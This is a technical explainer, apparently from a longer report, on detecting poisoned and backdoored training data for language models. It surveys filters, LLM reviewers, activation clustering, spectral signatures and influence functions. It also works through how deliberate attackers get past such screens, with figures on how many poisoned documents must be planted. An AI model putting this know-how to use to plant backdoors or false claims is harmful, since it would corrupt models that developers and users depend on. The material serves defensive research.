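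For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. Even this took 6,000 hours on H100 processors. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Such a strict filter should remove most advertising, including much of what GEO firms produce. But Llama 3 was instructed to judge whether a page was coherent, relevant to schoolwork and suitable for teaching, not whether it was true, so a clear, well-organised lesson with a wrong date would score well.

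Quality classifiers catch poisoned text that reads badly. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack whose training samples look unnatural because the researchers did not try to disguise them. A standard quality classifier put every sample in its lowest class, a recall of 100%, but a person would also find these samples strange at first sight.

Toxicity filters look for abuse, hatred and sexual content. The simplest use a word list. C4, an older collection, dropped any page that contained a word from a list of "bad words", which also removed harmless pages. FineWeb relied on its blocklist of adult sites, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic pages remain. A good toxicity filter might stop poisoned samples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests, since these usually have to contain harmful answers. It would miss a polite false claim about a vaccine,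 because the claim contains no abuse, hatred or sexual content.

### Perplexity

Developers can also filter text by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. They calculate each page's perplexity under a reference model and discard the pages that score too high. CC-100, another older collection, contains only text that had low perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia.

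Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 20. If gibberish with a perplexity of 100,000 replaces half of it, the perplexity of the whole page rises to the square root of 20 × 100,000, or about 1,400, which any sensible threshold will catch. If a three-token trigger replaces three ordinary tokens instead, and the model gives each token in the trigger a probability of one in a million, the page's perplexity rises only to 20.7, because the other 997 tokens outweigh the trigger. Adding a false but fluent statement would hardly change the page's perplexity.

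A lower threshold would catch more poisoned text, but it would also catch poems, parts lists and specialists' notes, which are hard to predict too. A reference model trained on Wikipedia gives better scores to pages that sound like Wikipedia. Measuring a short passage instead of the whole page would make a trigger stand out more, but it would also cause many more false alarms, since ordinary pages are full of unusual names.

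None of the steps in the Olmo 3 table uses perplexity, and leaving it out seems to be common. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on known attacks, including film reviews with a rare word as the trigger. A perplexity filter separated those reviews from the clean originals by only 3.4 percentage points, and the published pipelines the paper examined don't use one.

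### Poison that people have actually published

Zhang and colleagues also collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the protest service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers. Three of the researchers checked 322 of them by hand and found that 68% contained a false fact, broken logic, or a programming function that was misused or did not exist. One sample is a fluent sports report about a baseball team that does not exist.

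Poison Fountain's faulty code was then run through the filters that the developers of StarCoder2, a programming model, had used. 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories. The filters check a file's form, such as its structure, and Poison Fountain's files have the right form. This route is still hypothetical, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from repositories, and somebody would first have to upload the faulty files there.

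For text, the quality classifier seems to have favored poisoned pages over ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier from DCLM, an open pipeline that the Olmo 3 team largely followed. It scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of raw English web pages. This is probably because the service produces text in the style of technical documentation, which resembles a helpful answer much more than the average web page does. Using this classifier would increase the share of poison in the collection almost fourfold at that step.

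Text from crawler traps was less likely to survive the filters, and only 16.4% of it did. These traps are programs that lead a crawler through endless generated pages, mainly to waste its time, and the text on the pages makes little sense. The result depended heavily on how the text was laid out and hardly on whether it meant anything, so the low survival rate doesn't show that the filters can recognize nonsense.

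Some of this material is already in the archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three such services in Common Crawl, and one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb. One nonsensical page among trillions of tokens is harmless, but it shows that at least one page got past the training filters. Protesters disagreed about whether this would happen. In the Reddit discussions that the researchers read, users in 11 threads asserted that such output gets past the filters, while users in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

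### Language models as reviewers

Simple filters don't analyse the meaning of text, so some companies have a language model check the data. In July 2026, Jiang Cheng, who has labelled data for AI models for ten years, described one Chinese team's practice to Zhang and Wang. The team was training a language model on a subject with little available text, and it looked for official sources first. When it used open datasets, people checked a sample by hand and a model scored every item for grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy.

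None of the web pipelines above tests for factual accuracy, so in principle this check could catch the baseball team. "Values" seems to refer to political positions, since Jiang complained that foreign models gave ambiguous answers on ethnic questions. Jiang gave no figures for how much bad data the scan finds, and there is some reason to doubt how well it works. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria for defects that the human checkers had used. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human checkers, who scored 0.92 against one another.

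The most thorough test of reviewers is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.1-mini to review fine-tuning data in two ways. An uninformed reviewer looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 samples, then removed whatever matched them. An informed reviewer got a full description of the attack, including its target. The subtle poison consisted of short, harmless-looking answers that taught a model to favour a certain religion, country or politician.

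| Samples | Reviewer | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| Backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word | Not informed | 100% |
| Clean samples in the same dataset | Not informed | 6.0% |
| A separate clean dataset | Not informed | 7.8% |
| Subtle poison, four targets | Not informed | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Subtle poison, four targets | Informed | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The uninformed reviewer found clean data more suspicious than subtly poisoned data. After training on the data that the informed reviewer let through, GPT-4.1 still named the attacker's choice as its favourite in 22% to 66% of answers, depending on the target.

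These numbers somewhat understate the reviewer's ability. Draganov and colleagues had already removed every sample in which a similar reviewer detected the slant, which partly explains the low recall. Every sample in these datasets was also poisoned, and the attack depended on the share of poison, so a contractor who supplied only a small part of the data would have had less effect. An informed reviewer did very well against other disguised attacks. In one test it removed all 1,035 samples that carried a hidden code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones, but it had the codebook, which a real developer would not have.

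*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure with poison that was fluent and on topic. It compared three statistical detectors with a language model that rated the quality of each sample. Most configurations caught none of the poison, and the best one, a statistical detector, missed more than half of it.

A developer can also have a model rewrite the text instead of judging it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on samples that taught a model to answer harmful requests, the harmful content remained in 70% of documents but the trigger remained in only 6.7%. Rewriting could therefore be a decent defence against a backdoor that needs an exact string, even though it preserves most false claims. It was less reliable against Draganov and colleagues' poison. With one target, the rate in GPT-4.1 Mini was 24% after rewriting, compared with 78% when they only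 removed a random tenth of the samples, but with another target the rate went up.

For now, lost data and computing requirements limit these methods to small datasets. A false-positive rate of 7.8% would remove about 4,000 good samples from a fine-tuning set of 52,000, like Draganov and colleagues', and more than 750 million good documents from the Olmo 3 pool of 9.7 billion. A model needs roughly a third as much computing to read a token as to learn from it, so a reviewer the size of the model in training would add about a third to the computing needed for pretraining if it read the final training set once. A much smaller reviewer would be affordable, but it would also have less knowledge.

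### Filtering for a subject known in advance

A developer who knows what to look for can filter an entire pretraining set by meaning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text to try to produce models that know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The removed text was not poison, and most of it was probably accurate, but the experiment is the best evidence of what a targeted filter can do and what its drawbacks are.

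The researchers started with 24,453 documents on the subject and had a language model extract a list of typical terms. Software then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In pretraining, 91.58% of the documents had fewer than two and were kept without further checks. In the two-stage version, a classifier read the remaining 8.42% and decided which to remove. The classifier had been trained on 198,184 documents, some of them labelled by experts. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

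O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two terms from a list. The resulting models did poorly on questions about the dangerous subject but showed no loss of general ability. They also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use the information if the question included it, so the filter would not protect a system that retrieves a bad document.

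A developer worried about a particular false claim could use parts of this method, for instance to find every document about a certain drug. Removing them all would be a mistake because the model also needs the accurate ones. The developer would have to separate true statements about the drug from false ones, which neither a list of terms nor a topic classifier can do.

Poison on an unknown subject is much harder still to filter out. There are no 24,453 examples to learn from and no list of words to search for, so any page could be poisoned and no quick first step can clear nine-tenths of the documents. The filter also has less room for error. A model probably needs many documents to become competent in a branch of biology, so O'Brien and colleagues' filter could miss quite a few and still work. A backdoor may need only 250 documents, which is why Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against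 this kind of poisoning need near-perfect recall.

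## Statistical detection of anomalous samples

Anomaly detection looks for samples that differ statistically from the rest, so unlike a filter for a known subject, it does not need examples of what to remove. Companies that mention it seldom explain their method, and China's internet regulator did not name one when it reported that DeepSeek uses anomaly detection. The term could cover anything from checking the length of a page to retraining a model without that page.

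Most methods begin by turning each sample into a list of numbers. When a neural network processes a sample, each layer produces a set of internal values, called activations, and researchers use the activations of one layer to represent the sample. These numbers act as coordinates, just as two numbers give a point on a map. There are hundreds or thousands of them, but averages and distances work the same way, and samples that the network treats alike lie close together.

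### Distance from the centre or from near neighbours

The simplest detector averages all the points and flags the samples farthest from the average. This suits data of one kind, such as chest scans from one hospital. In web data, the average of recipes, court rulings and football reports resembles none of them, and a harmless page in an odd format may lie much farther from the average than a fluent page with a trigger.

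A near-neighbour detector measures the distance from each sample to its closest neighbours, for example the nearest ten, and flags samples for which that distance is large. It works better for a mixture of subjects. But 250 poisoned documents that resemble one another are each other's neighbours, so none of them looks isolated.

Comparing a sample with its neighbours is more useful when the data has labels, which web text lacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a near-neighbour defence against clean-label poisoning of image classifiers. Some clean-label attacks use a picture that looks correctly labelled to a person but that the network places among pictures of another class. A detector can find such a picture by comparing its label with its neighbours' labels.

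Detectors also work better if they can learn what is normal from verified data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier outlier detectors became much less effective without such data. When a detector learns from unverified data, any poison in that data helps define what counts as normal.

For language models, the published results are poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three text detectors on 100 poisoned samples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The detectors flagged the most unusual 2%. They mostly caught nothing, and the best configuration probably caught fewer than 40 of the poisoned samples.

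Poison can even look more ordinary than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poisoned training data that developers might use to raise their benchmark scores. In a collection of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. A filter for high perplexity, set to flag at most 5% of clean samples, caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others. After fine-tuning, the model's error on poisoned answers was also lower than on nearly all the clean ones. Flagging unusually low errors would have separated the two almost perfectly, but a developer would have to know to look for low errors, and the filter would also flag stock phrases and other harmless, predictable text.

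### Clustering a model's activations

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues started from the idea that a backdoored network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons, and that its activations should reflect the difference. For example, the network identifies a speed-limit sign by its usual features, but labels a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit because it detects both the stop sign and the sticker.

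Activation clustering trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training sample through it again and records the last hidden layer's activations. It sorts the samples by label and compresses each list of activations to ten numbers. The *k*-means algorithm then divides each class in two. It places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its samples until the groups stop changing.

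The algorithm always produces two groups, even if the class is clean, so somebody still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Their relative size is one clue. In the 2018 tests, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the idea to medical images, therefore treats the smaller group as suspicious only if it makes up at most 35% of the class.

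A more reliable but slower check is to train a new network without the suspicious group and have it label that group. The new network mostly gives clean samples the labels they already had. In tests on handwritten digits, it assigned at least 90% of the poisoned images to the digit they actually showed.

Activation clustering works only if poisoned samples form a separate, smaller group within a class. The 2021 overview reports that it fails when the trigger is as subtle as a single altered pixel, because the poisoned and clean activations then overlap. Web text poses a more basic problem because it has no classes to divide, and splitting the whole collection in two might simply separate computer code from prose.

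### Spectral signatures, step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction in which poison stands out. Their procedure has five steps, which they apply to each label separately:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record a representation *r* of every sample.
2. Calculate the mean representation *m* and subtract it from each *r*.
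3. Find the direction *v* along which the resulting points vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the mean along *v*.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

Suppose a class has eight clean samples at *x* = 0, four with *y* = 0.5 and four with *y* = −0.5, and two poisoned samples at (4, 0). The mean is (0.8, 0). The samples vary much more in *x* than in *y*, so *v* lies along the *x* axis. Along that axis, each clean sample is 0.8 from the mean and scores 0.8² = 0.64, while each poisoned sample is 3.2 from the mean and scores 3.2² = 10.24. Removing the two highest-scoring samples therefore removes exactly the two poisoned samples.

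Now move the poisoned points to (0.4, 0), so that their shift is smaller than the natural spread of the clean points.

| | Poison at (4, 0) | Poison at (0.4, 0) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | (0.8, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| Variance along *x* | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Variance along *y* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Direction *v* | *x* axis | *y* axis |
| Score of each clean point | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Score of each poisoned point | 10.24 | 0 |

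The direction of greatest variance is now the one in which clean samples differ from each other. The poisoned points get the lowest scores, so the procedure removes only clean data.

The share of poison matters as well as its distance. If a fraction *ε* of the points is poisoned, at distance *d* from the clean centre, and the clean points have a spread of *s*, the variance towards the poison is *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² and the variance across it is (1 − *ε*)*s*². The direction *v* therefore points to the poison only if

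*d*² > *s*²/*ε*.

In the example, *ε* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, so the poison has to be more than about 1.12 away. A shift of 1, twice the spread, would still not be detected. Tran and colleagues proved a similar rule for data with any number of dimensions. Their method is guaranteed to separate the groups if the squared distance between the two means is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The method can also work with smaller shifts.

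### The 2018 results

Both methods did extremely well on small datasets with a lot of poison.

| Method | Data | Poison in the target class | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Activation clustering | MNIST, handwritten digits | 10% | 99.97% of samples sorted correctly |
| Activation clustering | LISA, traffic signs | 15% and 33% | 100% sorted correctly |
| Activation clustering | Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | 10% | 100% sorted correctly |
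| Spectral signatures | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 5% | 97.4% of poison removed |
| Spectral signatures | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10% | 99.8% of poison removed |

The spectral figures combine 18 attacks at each poisoning level. A level of 5% meant adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones with the target label. The worst run left 57 of the 250 in the training set, but its backdoor was fairly weak, working on 74% of test images. After removal and retraining, it worked on 2%. Developers most need detection when the network has learned the backdoor well, which may also be when detection is easiest.

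Both methods needed the representation. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues clustered the digits by their raw pixels instead, they sorted only 58.6% correctly. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison in raw images either. They also could not separate clean from poisoned samples by the lengths of the representation vectors alone, because the two groups' lengths overlapped too much.

Tran and colleagues removed one and a half times as many images as they expected to be poisoned. At the 5% level, this means removing 375 images from each of the ten labels, although only one was poisoned, so the procedure discards about 7% of the clean data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not insert a backdoor into the traffic-sign network with 10% poison or less, so that test provides little evidence about rare poison.

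*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that had correct-looking labels and were barely separable from clean ones. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them was poisoned.

### Code models, where the settings decide the result

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of computer code, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned using three kinds of trigger. Without a defence, every attack worked 100% of the time.

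Earlier researchers had usually scored code samples along the ten directions of greatest variance instead of one, and removed 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. Each arrow in the table goes from the attack's success rate with those settings to its rate with the best of the 28 settings that Le and colleagues tried.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same in every sample | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
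| Varied at random | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Adapted to each program | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

The method did worse with more poison, even though a larger *ε* should make the poison easier to detect. This is probably because 1% poison was already enough for a perfect attack. If 10% of the data is poisoned and a screen removes nine-tenths of the poison, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned.

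This would also explain why recall poorly predicted protection. Le and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between recall and how well the defence stopped the attack, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. The correlation was 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. In an experiment with spoken commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter removed 99% of the poisoned samples but left 54, and a few dozen were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate.

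The best number of directions depended on how much of the data was poisoned. At 1% poison, using ten or more directions cut the attack's average success rate to 10.8%, while using fewer left it at 97.8%. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better. A developer does not know how much of the data is poisoned, if any, so cannot use these results to choose the right number.

Le and colleagues also tried a more recent language model for code, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters. They poisoned 1% of its data and chose a setting for the defence to suit that share. The attacks still succeeded 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the trigger. The defence weakened all but the simplest trigger, which was the same piece of code every time.

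### Fine-tuning sets for language models

Fine-tuning data has no class labels either, but each sample has a question and an answer, and some newer methods look for patterns in the answers. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with translation data in which every poisoned answer contained a malicious phrase. They grouped the answers by wording, expecting the poisoned ones to form tight clusters.

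Clustering alone flagged no clean samples when 2% or 5% of the data was poisoned, but it flagged between 23% and 44% of clean samples when only 1% was. On the full dataset, it needed more than the 256 gigabytes of memory available.

They solved both problems by first having a small translation model produce its own version of each text. Only samples that differed sharply from this version went on to clustering, which made the poison a larger share of a smaller set. In their main tests, the combination caught at least about 96% of the poison with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. On data with no poison, however, it removed up to 9.4% of the samples, because the procedure keeps the loosest cluster and discards the rest. It also works only for tasks where a second model can produce a similar answer, which is much easier for a translation than for an essay.

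Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each sample without comparing it with others. They calculate its gradient, the change in the model's weights that would best reduce the error on that sample. For one layer, the gradient is a table of numbers, which a standard technique can split into separate patterns of different strengths. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 strongest patterns, convert their strengths into shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆ that add up to 1, and compute

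*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ ln *p*₁₆)/ln 16.

The result is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The researchers expected higher values for poisoned samples, because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from them.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. With 10% of the samples poisoned, it caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations. Average recall stayed at 100% when they varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. On clean datasets, it wrongly removed 2.8% of the samples on average, compared with 20.6% and 26.6% for two clustering methods.

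These are the best results for a language model among the methods here, but the poison was conspicuous. Every poisoned answer ended with an instruction to click on a link, which would be unusual in an answer to a trivia question. The test doesn't show whether the method would catch a fluent false claim. The lowest poison share tested was 1%, about 10,000 times the share of 250 documents in a collection of 260 million, and Zhao and colleagues did not test pretraining.

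In collections of captioned pictures, a detector can also compare each picture with its caption. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that combines several rankings of the samples. Across 19 poisoned collections, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Three other filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%.

### Measuring what a sample does to the model

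Anomaly detection can flag harmless samples and miss harmful ones that look ordinary. The most direct way to measure a sample's effect is to train the model twice, with and without it, and compare the results. For the Olmo 3 web pool, testing every document this way would take 9.7 billion extra training runs. It could also miss the poison entirely, because if 249 documents are enough to install a backdoor, removing any one of 250 changes almost nothing.

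Influence functions estimate the effect of a sample without retraining. The developer picks an output to explain, such as a false answer, and calculates its gradient *g*(output). The influence of a training document is then

*g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document),

where *H* here stands for the Hessian, a table describing how the training error curves as the weights change. Apart from that correction, the formula measures how far two gradients point the same way. In a model with only two weights, suppose the false answer has the gradient (1, 0). A document with the gradient (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.8 and probably taught the model something similar, while one with the gradient (0, 1) scores 0.

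This is useful after a user has reported a false answer, but before release the developer usually has no such answer to start from. Tran and colleagues also noted that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, which do not affect typical test examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for text-summarisation models that does not need a bad output. It averages each sample's influence over 1,000 clean documents and passes samples with unusually large scores to a second filter. This should work for poison that affects ordinary summaries, but it might miss a stealthy backdoor, which could have little influence on clean documents.

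Even with a bad output to start from, tests on backdoors have given mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions identified the poisoned samples well when there was one trigger, but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew. Simply comparing the model's representations of the samples worked better.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got worse results from influence functions and related methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each method a prompt that had already set off the backdoor. On average, between 2 and 10 of each method's 100 highest-ranked training samples were poisoned, about what random picks would give. Their own method compares samples by the model's representation at the end of the prompt and the change that training would make to the representation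 at the start of the answer. Nearly all of its top 250 samples were poisoned. It would be good for investigating an incident, but a developer who has never seen the backdoor at work could not use it.

False claims need a different test, because many documents may repeat the same claim. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the recall of TRAK, a leading attribution method, fell from about 90% to below 10%, and that of EK-FAC, another such method, fell from 70% to 45%. Poisoning campaigns depend on repetition, so this drop makes the methods less useful for finding them.

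Part of the problem is that a gradient shrinks once the model has learned a fact. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so a token predicted with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its most relevant tokens, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Comparing representations had worked well on backdoors but did badly here. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts involved distinctive words. Someone tracing a false claim about a rare drug should probably start by searching for the drug's name.

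### Assumptions and costs in pretraining

The formula for spectral signatures shows how hard rare poison is to find. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, 1/√*ε* is about 1,020, where *ε* is the poisoned fraction. To be detected, the poison's distance from the centre would have to be more than 1,000 times the clean documents' spread, or about 2,500 times for Tran and colleagues' guarantee to apply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that attackers need about the same number of documents however large the dataset is, so the *ε* they need shrinks as datasets grow.

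It would help to first divide the data into groups of equal size. With 480 groups, like the Olmo 3 team's 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, the factor would fall to about 47 if all the poison were in one group, which is still a very large distance.

The costs below are rough estimates that count the original training run as 1 and one reading of the same data as a third.

| Method | What has to be true of the poison | Computing for a pretraining set |
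|---|---|---|
| Distance or near neighbours | It lies far from the centre, or in a sparse area | One reading by a model of any size, then a search for neighbours |
| Activation clustering | It forms a separate, smaller group within a class | About 2⅓: train, read everything again, retrain |
| Spectral signatures | It is distant and common enough to dominate the variance | About 2⅓, as for clustering |
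| Influence estimates | Single samples measurably affect the output under test | About 3: train, compute a gradient for every document, retrain |

A developer could avoid most of this work by taking the representations from an existing small model. But according to Tran and colleagues, poisoned samples stand out because the model has learned the backdoor, and a model that has never trained on those samples has not learned it.

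Influence estimates can also require too much storage. The full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes per document at two bytes per number. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a compressed form that keeps 64 numbers per layer, down from 1,024 in an earlier form, and reports that it has made the approach usable on models with 70 billion parameters. At four bytes per number, a model with 100 such layers would need about 26 kilobytes per document, or roughly 250 terabytes for the Olmo 3 pool, which a large developer could store.

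GradSentry avoids both the first training run and the storage, because it uses the model as it was before fine-tuning and keeps one score per sample. Zhao and colleagues measured scoring times of 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, scoring 9.7 billion documents would take 54,000 to 135,000 processor-hours, and probably more, because many web pages are longer than the samples in their tests. A fine-tuning set of 52,000 samples would take 17 to 43 minutes.

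## Why a deliberate attacker can pass a screen

Suppose that an attack needs *k* poisoned documents in the training set and that a screen has recall *q*. On average a fraction 1 − *q* of the poison gets through, so the number of poisoned documents that have to reach the screen is about

*k*/(1 − *q*).

In the table, *k* is 250, the number that worked at every model size in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The last column is for an attacker who can only post comments on other people's websites. It uses the survival rate of about 0.13% that Graf and colleagues measured, and assumes that the screen runs after the ordinary filters.

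| Recall of the screen | Poisoned documents that must reach it | Comments to post |
|---|---:|---:|
| No screen | 250 | 190,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 190 million |

A screen with 90% recall lets through an average of 250 documents when an attacker plants 2,500, but fewer than 250 will get through about half the time. Planting 2,800 raises the attacker's chance of getting at least 250 through to about 97%. In the same experiment, an attack with 100 documents failed, so a screen that let through no more than 100 would have been good enough. That requires 96% recall if the attacker plants 2,500 documents and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000.

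All of this assumes that the screen catches each document independently of the others. But the documents in one attack usually have something in common. If they all contain the same rare string and the screen looks for rare strings, it will catch every one, and planting a hundred times as many won't help. If none of them has a feature that the screen looks for, they all get through and 250 are enough.

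A screen can have high average recall and still fail against a deliberate attacker. One that catches every attack of nine kinds and none of a tenth has an average recall of 90% across the ten kinds, but it would not stop an attacker who used the tenth. Similarly, the language model that reviewed fine-tuning data for Draganov and colleagues caught the conspicuous trigger every time but almost none of the subtle poison.

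A shared feature can also expose the documents that a screen missed. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents to get 250 past a screen, the screen flags the other 24,750. If somebody notices an odd phrase repeated in the flagged documents, a simple search for it will find the 250 that passed.

### What false alarms cost

Whether anyone checks the documents a screen flags depends on how many clean documents are in the collection. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a screen flags 260,000 clean documents in a collection of 260 million.

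Discarding the flagged documents removes only a thousandth of the text, far less than ordinary formatting rules do. But the loss may be uneven. A screen that flags unusual strings could remove most of the documentation for an obscure program and hardly any news.

At a minute each, one person would need about two years to read the 260,000 flagged documents, which a large company could pay for. At the same false-alarm rate, the Olmo 3 pool of 9.7 billion documents would produce 9.7 million false alarms, which would take about 80 years of work to read. A minute may also be too short to see what is wrong with a well-written page. Developers can therefore remove flagged documents automatically in many cases where checking them would take too much work.

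If flagged documents are removed automatically, nobody learns about the attack. Having reviewers read a random sample of them would be a reasonable compromise. If the attacker plants 2,500 documents and the screen flags 2,250, poison makes up about 0.9% of the flagged documents, and a random sample of 4,000 would contain about 34 poisoned ones. A sample of the same size from the whole collection would probably contain none. Reviewers would likely notice 34 pages with the same strange phrase, but they might miss 34 unobjectionable pages about the same company.

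Since developers can discard text with so little loss, they might also lower the threshold and discard much more. This only works if the screen ranks poison as more suspicious than clean text. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on Llama-7B with 10,000 training samples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half of the data with the highest training error removed 48% of the poison, slightly less than the 50% that would be expected from discarding half at random. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and a refusal is easier to learn than a proper answer, so the poisoned samples did not have unusually high error.

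### Attacks designed around a screen

The poison in that test was not designed to beat the filter. An adaptive attacker knows which defence the developer uses and designs the poison to evade it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested such attacks against five anomaly detectors, including ones based on distance from the centre of a class, near neighbours and training error. Each detector removed the most unusual 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

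Older attacks, designed without considering defences, failed against these detectors. The new ones raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. A basic version of one attack raised the spam filter's error rate to 10% against the detector based on training error, while a version that took the detector into account raised it to about 24%.

Koh and colleagues pointed out that anomaly detectors are good at finding errors that arise independently, such as noise. An attacker chooses all the poisoned samples together, so each can look normal while their combined effect is large. For example, adding a hundred people who are 190 centimetres tall to a survey of heights would raise the average, although none of them is unusual individually. The researchers therefore doubted that better detectors would solve the problem.

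Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a poison in language models too. A developer who tests a contractor's batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then get a backdoor when training on a larger dataset that includes the batch.

The 2018 results cover only linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks, and attacks meant to cause errors in general, not to install a backdoor. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. How much damage an attacker could do depended on the dataset, since earlier work had proved that simple detectors were enough to limit the damage on two image datasets.

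### Evidence from language models

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against their subtle poison, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other detectors that work on numerical representations of the text. After filtering with any of these four, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's favourite in 30% to 82% of answers, depending on the detector and the target. Removing a random tenth of the data instead gave a range of 36% to 78%. The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, which no real developer would have, and it stopped the attack for only one of four targets.

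This was a hard test for an anomaly detector because every sample was poisoned, which left no clean majority to compare with. The recall formula also does not fit this attack well, because the share of poisoned samples matters more than the count. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so adding clean data would weaken the attack.

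It is also unclear how robust the effect is. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning depends on the settings of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappears with full fine-tuning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences for certain animals can pass through paraphrased text despite strict filtering of its content, but the effect was strong for only two of the five preferences, and the experiment used only one model.

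Draganov and colleagues' attack may work differently, because it carries over between unrelated families of models, which subliminal learning usually does not. But its success rate ranged from 6% to 96% with three further models, so an attacker who couldn't test the result on the developer's own model would be taking a considerable risk.

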